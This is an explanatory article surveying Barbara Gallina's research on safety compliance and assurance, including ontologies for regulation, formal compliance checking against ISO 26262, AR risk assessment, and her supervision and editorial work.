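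Gallina, Steierhoffer, Olesen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Towards an Ontology for Process Compliance with the Machinery Legislations* how technical committees interpret legal requirements and publish the result as standards, which each company then interprets again in its internal processes. A change in the law may therefore affect an instruction on a factory floor, and someone has to trace that effect through the standards and the company's processes.

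Their solution is an ontology, a formal description of concepts and the relations between them that a computer can search and check. With links from each internal instruction to a standard, and from the standard to the law, a compliance manager could trace which instructions a new law affects. The accuracy of the results would depend on people having entered the links correctly and completely.

Car manufacturers sell different versions of a car in different countries, and each version changes over time. A feature may be compulsory in one jurisdiction and forbidden in another. *An Ontology-based Representation for Shaping Product Evolution in Regulated Industries* (Gallina, Dibowski and Schweizer, 2024) uses an ontology to represent how legislation limits these versions.

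The same three researchers turned to change management in *Regulatory Compliance-aware System Change Management via an Ontology-based Approach* (2025). Regulations overlap and depend on each other, so a new feature can bring a vehicle under stricter rules. For instance, if a carmaker updated a driver-assistance system to steer without supervision, the car might have to meet automated-driving requirements that had not applied before. It is much cheaper to discover this before building the feature than afterwards.

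In September 2026, Gallina and Thomas Young Olesen, the compliance manager at Grundfos, applied the approach to software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software, including those from other suppliers. If a component has a security flaw, a manufacturer can search its lists to see which products contain it.

*SBOM Adoption State of Play* (2026), a study by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, describes such lists as a key mechanism for managing vulnerabilities and complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. The act, which becomes fully applicable in December 2027, legally requires digital products entering the EU market to be secure by design.

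The required format varies between jurisdictions, so a company that sells pumps worldwide may have to provide much the same information in several formats. In *Ontology-based SBOM (Software Bill of Materials) Cross-Jurisdiction Compliance*, Gallina and Olesen first record what a selection of formats have in common and where they differ, as the 2012 process line did for safety processes. They then reuse constraints from their earlier work to check whether a list is valid, and provide a reusable pattern for arguing that it complies in several jurisdictions.

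Their paper covers the format of the lists but not how companies create and maintain them, which also varies between jurisdictions. A list in a valid format can still omit a component, just as a team can follow a prescribed process and overlook a hazard. But automation is better suited to checking formats than to judging safety, because a computer can determine whether a required field is present.

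The papers with Bosch and Grundfos have co-authors who work at those companies, so the papers are more likely to address real problems. No one has yet published a measurement of how much time or money the ontologies have saved either company.

### Should safety include mental harm?

In *Assurance of Software-Intensive Medical Devices* (2023), De la Vara, Gallina and colleagues start from the use of software to treat mental illnesses such as schizophrenia. They argue that anyone who justifies the dependability of such a device should consider whether it could cause mental harm, which safety cases usually leave out. They knew of no earlier publication on system assurance that had considered mental harm.

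The case is strong for these devices. If a program for people with schizophrenia displays a message that makes a patient's paranoia worse, it has aggravated the illness it was meant to treat, even though nobody was physically injured and the electronics may have worked perfectly. A safety case that considered only electric shocks and burns would miss the most important risk.

In April 2024, Gallina extended the question to road vehicles in a workshop paper, *Safety of the Intended Functionality: What about Mental Harm?* Safety of the intended functionality is a field of car safety that deals with hazards in systems that have not broken down. For example, a self-driving car might always stop in time but brake so late that it terrifies its passengers. ISO 26262 leaves some room for such cases, since its definition of harm includes damage to a person's health as well as physical injury.

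This would be difficult to put into practice. Engineers can test whether a car hits an obstacle, but people react very differently to the same ride, and a passenger's anxiety may have other causes. A safety case would also need a threshold to distinguish illness from a moment of fright. Without one, engineers could divert time from preventing crashes to reducing minor discomfort. The argument is therefore easier to accept for psychiatric devices, where doctors already assess patients' mental health, than for cars.

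Gallina's latest work in this direction is *A SlowTech-based questionnaire for Paving the Way to a Sustainable Human/AI Collaboration*, which Mälardalen University lists for a technology-ethics conference in November 2026. She does not appear to have published the questions. The term "SlowTech" probably comes from *Slow Tech* (2014), a paper that introduced it to describe information technology that is "good, clean and fair", meaning centred on people, environmentally sustainable and socially desirable.

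## Doctoral students, editing and conference committees

Gallina's doctoral students worked on two problems that process lines and generated arguments leave unsolved. Someone must still check each process plan against the standard, and accidents can still happen under a good process if a worker misreads a display or has too little time.

### Main and assistant supervision

A doctoral student in Sweden has a main supervisor and at least one assistant supervisor. Gallina's staff page at Mälardalen University lists her as main supervisor of one student, Soheila Sheikh Bahaei, and assistant supervisor of five.

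That list omits Julieth Castellanos Ardila, whose doctoral thesis names Gallina as "principal supervisor" and Faiz Ul Muram as "assistant supervisor". Gallina has therefore been main supervisor for at least two completed doctorates. The list is also out of date, since it marks the five assistant supervisions as "former" but not the supervision of Sheikh Bahaei, who defended in 2023.

The staff page gives no universities or years for the five. Irfan Sljivo defended at Mälardalen in October 2018. For the other four, the table gives the dates of their papers with Gallina, taken from Mälardalen University's publication list.

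| Student | Gallina's role | Defence or joint papers | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Julieth Castellanos Ardila | Main | Defence, September 2021 | Automated compliance checking |
| Soheila Sheikh Bahaei | Main | Defence, March 2023 | Risks of augmented reality |
| Irfan Sljivo | Assistant | Defence, October 2018 | Safety contracts |
| Simin Cai | Assistant | Papers, 2018–2020 | Data aggregation and real-time transactions |
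| Sami Alajrami | Assistant | Paper, 2017 | Cloud-based software processes |
| Damir Nesic | Assistant | Papers, 2021 | Safety cases for product lines |
| Carmen Carlan | Assistant | Papers, 2020–2022 | Keeping safety cases up to date |

### Turning a clause into a rule

ISO 26262 requires a carmaker to plan its safety work and to have someone compare the plan with the standard. Comparing them by hand takes a long time. *A Safety-centered Planning-time Framework for Automated Process Compliance Checking* (Castellanos Ardila, 2021) cites a compliance matrix for European space standards that contains 38,569 requirements. Requirements also refer to one another and sometimes conflict, and a company may have several plans to check.

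Castellanos Ardila translated standards into Formal Contract Logic, a language that Guido Governatori developed for business contracts. The language can express what people must do, must not do and may do. This suits safety standards, which often let a company skip or change a step if it can justify doing so.

For example, ISO 26262 requires engineers to describe the design of each software unit in particular notations, which depend on how critical the software is. They may use other notations if they explain why these still meet the requirement. Castellanos Ardila and Gallina, in *Formal Contract Logic Based Patterns for Facilitating Compliance Checking against ISO 26262*, turn this into two rules and a ranking, which look like this in simplified form:

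- r1: specify units ⇒ [obligation] use mandatory notations
- r2: provide rationale ⇒ [permission] do not use mandatory notations
- r2 > r1

The arrow means the conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, and the last line makes r2 the stronger rule. A plan that leaves out the mandatory notations therefore violates the standard unless it includes a rationale.

A computer cannot use these rules to check whether the rationale is good. The exception template in the 2021 thesis is stricter and also requires a suitably qualified expert to verify the rationale.

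The logic also distinguishes obligations by timing. Some apply throughout a process, while others need to be fulfilled only once. Some of these one-time obligations can be fulfilled before they take effect. The 2017 paper and the thesis represent the same clause differently on this point, so a company that chose its notations at the start of a project could fail the rule in the paper but pass it in the thesis.

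Another pattern in the paper covers clauses that offer two methods joined by "or", such as implementing a design as a model or directly as source code. Castellanos Ardila and Gallina take this to mean that a team may select only one. Under their rules, the team must select source code unless it selects a model. But the rules don't forbid selecting both, so a plan that did so would pass.

These are small discrepancies in short examples, but a full standard would leave room for many more. Castellanos Ardila acknowledges in the thesis that engineers need a way to verify that no requirement is lost or distorted in translation. One suggestion there is that standards bodies publish formal versions themselves, which would be an improvement because the people who wrote a clause would decide what it means.

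### Checking a process plan

Castellanos Ardila's framework, ACCEPT, combines two existing programs. In EPF Composer, a process engineer draws the plan and labels each task with its effects, such as "provides the architectural design". Regorous, a compliance checker from the Australian research agency CSIRO, then compares the labelled plan with the rules.

*Facilitating Automated Compliance Checking of Processes in the Safety-critical Context* (Castellanos Ardila, 2019) describes how Regorous checks a plan for compliance. Regorous goes through one possible sequence of tasks. At each task, it adds the new effects to the earlier ones and works out which obligations now apply. It then determines which of them the plan has fulfilled, violated or left pending, and whether the plan makes up for any violation in a way the rules accept. It repeats this for every possible sequence, and the plan fully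 complies only if every sequence does.

The thesis applies this to a short plan for designing software units. ISO 26262 prohibits the team from specifying the units until it has the architectural design and the safety requirements. The first task provides both, which lifts the prohibition. The second task, specifying the units, obliges the team to use the mandatory notations, but has no label showing that it will. Regorous reports a violation, and the engineer can add the missing guidance or justify a different choice.

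ACCEPT can find omissions in a plan, but the engineer assigns the labels by hand, and Regorous does not check whether they are true. If someone labels a task "uses the mandatory notations", the plan passes even if nobody on the team knows how to use them.

Castellanos Ardila first presented the approach in a thesis for the licentiate, a Swedish degree that many doctoral students take partway to the doctorate. At that stage, in March 2019, the approach had been tested only on academic examples, as Castellanos Ardila (2019) states in *Facilitating Automated Compliance Checking of Processes against Safety Standards*. The doctoral thesis added a survey of practitioners, a case from space software and a case from medical devices.

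The survey respondents, mostly consultants, had checked compliance in 13 countries. They described manual checking as slow and prone to error, and liked being able to trace a violation to its source. They were more hesitant about the formal logic, and found it hard to represent compliance information in the tool. They judged a worked example, so their stated willingness to use the method is only weak evidence that they would use it in their jobs.

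In *Compliance-aware Engineering Process Plans*, Castellanos Ardila, Gallina and Governatori found that building the models for the space case took significant effort. They argue that the effort is worthwhile in the long term because engineers can reuse the models.

In the medical case, Castellanos Ardila measured reuse by modelling the risk-analysis part of the 2007 version of ISO 14971, a standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and counting what had to be new for the 2012 and 2019 versions. The percentages below are calculated from the thesis's counts. For effects, the thesis gives 92.3% and 61.3% instead, apparently because of small arithmetic errors.

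| Material | New for 2012 | Reused | New for 2019 | Reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process elements | 1 of 9 | 88.9% | 4 of 10 | 60.0% |
| Effects | 2 of 27 | 92.6% | 12 of 32 | 62.5% |
| Labels on the plan | 1 of 26 | 96.2% | 13 of 32 | 59.4% |

A company that already used ACCEPT could keep much of its material when this standard changed. But a company that checks plans by hand has no effects or labels to reuse, because they exist only for the automatic check. The percentages therefore do not show that ACCEPT takes less work than a checklist. Castellanos Ardila left it to future research to compare the time and cost of ACCEPT with those of manual checking.

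According to Mälardalen University's *Julieth Patricia Castellanos Ardila, Senior Lecturer*, the former student now teaches and researches safety there. Castellanos Ardila's courses have included one in 2020 and 2021 on certifying safety-critical systems, which covered methods for automated compliance checking.

### Tracing human failure to its causes

Augmented reality (AR) adds computer-generated information to a person's view of the real world. For example, a parking display might draw guide lines over a camera image. Even if the lines are accurate, a driver who doesn't understand them can have a collision. An analysis that covers only the electronics would miss this risk.

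In *Organizational Changes-aware Safety-centered Risk Assessment in Augmented Reality-equipped Socio-technical Systems*, Sheikh Bahaei (2023) developed the Framework for Risk Assessment in AR-equipped socio-technical systems (FRAAR) to include such failures. Socio-technical systems include people and organisations as well as machines.

An analyst first lists the machines, people and organisations involved, then divides each into components. A person's components include detecting, deciding and executing, and an organisation's include its working conditions and the time pressure it creates. The analyst then writes rules for how each component responds to faulty input, and finally uses a technique called Concerto-FLA to calculate how a failure spreads through the system.

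The rules distinguish failures in which an output is missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. A wrong output is "subtle" if the user cannot detect the error and "coarse" if the user can. A component may create a failure, pass it on, turn it into another kind or stop it.

In one of Sheikh Bahaei's examples, from a parking system made by the company Xylon, a monitoring component stops a failure. A road authority has not adapted its parking-space markings for AR, so the display may mislead drivers. The component detects the problem and warns the driver, who stops relying on the display and parks correctly.

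In the second case study, a worker and a robot assemble a diesel engine. The robot carries a 4.3 kg rocker shaft and provides the force to install it, while the worker positions it accurately. A projector displays instructions and a danger zone on the work table. If the worker's hands are under the shaft at the wrong moment, the injury could be serious.

In one failure scenario, pressure from investors leads the company to adopt a strategy of higher production. Managers change the process and redefine the task so that the worker and robot must work faster. Time pressure affects the worker's mental state, then their processing of information and their decisions. The worker then reaches under the shaft as the robot brings it in.

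FRAAR represents this as a subtle error that passes from the strategy through each component to the worker's decision. It becomes a coarse error when the worker acts on the decision, because the wrong movement is visible. Sheikh Bahaei uses a machinery safety standard to rate the required safety performance as level c, the middle of a scale from a to e.

In a second scenario, a pattern on the table makes the worker misread the projected information, which leads to the same dangerous movement. The company could replace the table or change the display, but neither would help with time pressure, so it is useful to trace a failure to its source even when the accident looks the same.

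The proposed remedies are less precise than the tracing. The safety requirement for the first scenario is that the company must provide an "evaluation for financialized strategies", but it does not specify who should evaluate a strategy or what result would show that the work is too fast to be safe.

Sheikh Bahaei evaluated the FRAAR framework in three ways. It supported every step of risk assessment in the relevant robot safety standards. It could represent 28 of the 29 entries in a published classification of failures between humans and robots, all except violations of social norms. Of the 41 possible sources of risk that Sheikh Bahaei identified, 16 concerned AR or organisational change.

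The second result shows that the framework covers almost every known kind of failure, but not that an analyst would think of the right one. In all the scenarios, Sheikh Bahaei chose which component failed and then traced the consequences. The last result describes the researcher's own list of risks and does not measure how many accidents they cause.

The engine case also relied on a published description of the robot and on product specifications, without direct observation of workers. Sheikh Bahaei acknowledges the simplifications and some unavoidable subjectivity. A stronger test would have several analysts assess the same factory, some with FRAAR and some without, and compare the hazards they found.

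FRAAR can also produce probabilities, but these depend heavily on the analyst's inputs. In an industrial monitoring example, Sheikh Bahaei assumes a 0.9 probability that the organisation has failed to adapt its rules and training to AR. The calculated probability that the user fails to act is 0.889, which mostly reflects that assumption.

Mälardalen University lists a January 2024 journal article by Sheikh Bahaei and Gallina on the robot case. The thesis may also help explain Gallina's later appointments in Toulouse. The external examiner at the defence, Philippe Palanque, came from Toulouse's Paul Sabatier University and co-authored work with Gallina in September 2026. His computer science laboratory, IRIT, is a joint institute of several Toulouse universities, including both of Gallina's hosts.

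### Contracts, belief and machine learning

Sljivo worked on reusing a component's safety argument in a new setting. A safety contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee. For brake software, it might guarantee a certain stopping distance if the vehicle weighs no more than two tonnes. An engineer who wanted to use the software in a heavier van could see at once that the guarantee no longer applied.

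In *A Method to Generate Reusable Safety Case Argument-Fragments from Compositional Safety Analysis* (2016), Sljivo, Gallina, Carlson and colleagues generate parts of a safety case from such contracts and the evidence attached to them. They tried the method on a component reused in a wheel loader. Contracts handle changes of context more directly than process lines do, but only for assumptions that someone has written down.

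Engineers never know for certain that every claim in a safety case is true, so *A Probabilistic Model of Belief in Safety Cases* (2021), by Nesic, Nyberg and Gallina, treats belief in the argument as a probability.

A calculation, which is not from their paper, shows why this matters. If an argument needs ten independent claims to be true and an assessor is 99% sure of each, the assessor should be only about 90% sure of all ten together. With 100 such claims, the figure falls to about 37%. Real claims are rarely independent, and someone has to justify the initial 99%, so a precise result can still depend on guesswork.

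Carlan studied how to keep a safety case valid as a system changes, which is a particular problem for machine-learning components. Developers train these components on examples, and part of the safety argument is that the examples were good enough. If a carmaker extends a self-driving system from daytime to night-time use, the carmaker may need new images and new performance tests.

In *Automating Safety Argument Change Impact Analysis for Machine Learning Components* (2022), Carlan, Gauerhof, Gallina and colleagues present a partly automated way to find the safety arguments affected by a change. When the conditions a component must handle change, their tool traces the effects to the datasets and performance requirements, then recommends what engineers should do. They demonstrated it on a component that detects pedestrians for automated driving. The demonstration shows that the method can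 work on a realistic task, but not how often it would miss an affected argument.

Gallina returned to the subject of her own doctorate through Cai's research. In 2020, Cai, Gallina, Dag Nyström and Cristina Seceleanu published a method for specifying and automatically verifying transactions that must be atomic and meet deadlines. Alajrami's paper with Gallina and Alexander Romanovsky is about assigning tasks to software teams in different countries.

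### Editing, committees and reviewing

Gallina has also helped to select and publish other people's research. In computer science, much of this work takes place at conferences. Chairs organise a conference or its selection of papers, programme committee members review the submissions, and editors prepare the resulting volume or a related journal issue.

Her best-documented editorial work concerns software reuse. With Rafael Capilla and Carlos Cetina, she edited the proceedings of the 2018 International Conference on Software Reuse (ICSR). The volume contains 9 full papers and 2 short papers, chosen from 29 submissions. The three editors and John Favaro then wrote an article on past and emerging trends in reuse for a related journal issue, which appeared in August 2019.

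Gallina and Michel Cukier edited a special section of the journal *Information and Software Technology* for the 2019 International Symposium on Software Reliability Engineering (ISSRE). Mälardalen University dates it to August 2020.

Mälardalen University describes Gallina as "co-organizer, co-chair, and/or PC member" of a group of conferences and workshops. The group includes ISSRE, SAFECOMP and DSN, which are major meetings on dependability, as well as ICSR and SPLC, which concern reuse and product lines, and EuroSPI, which concerns process improvement. The university doesn't say which role she had at each or when, although chairing a conference is a much larger job than reviewing a few papers for it.

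Gallina received awards for distinguished service as a reviewer from ISSRE, a reliability conference, in 2021 and from SPLC, a product-line conference, in 2025. Her research combines these two fields. She also serves as an expert evaluator for the European Commission, though the university gives no dates for this role.
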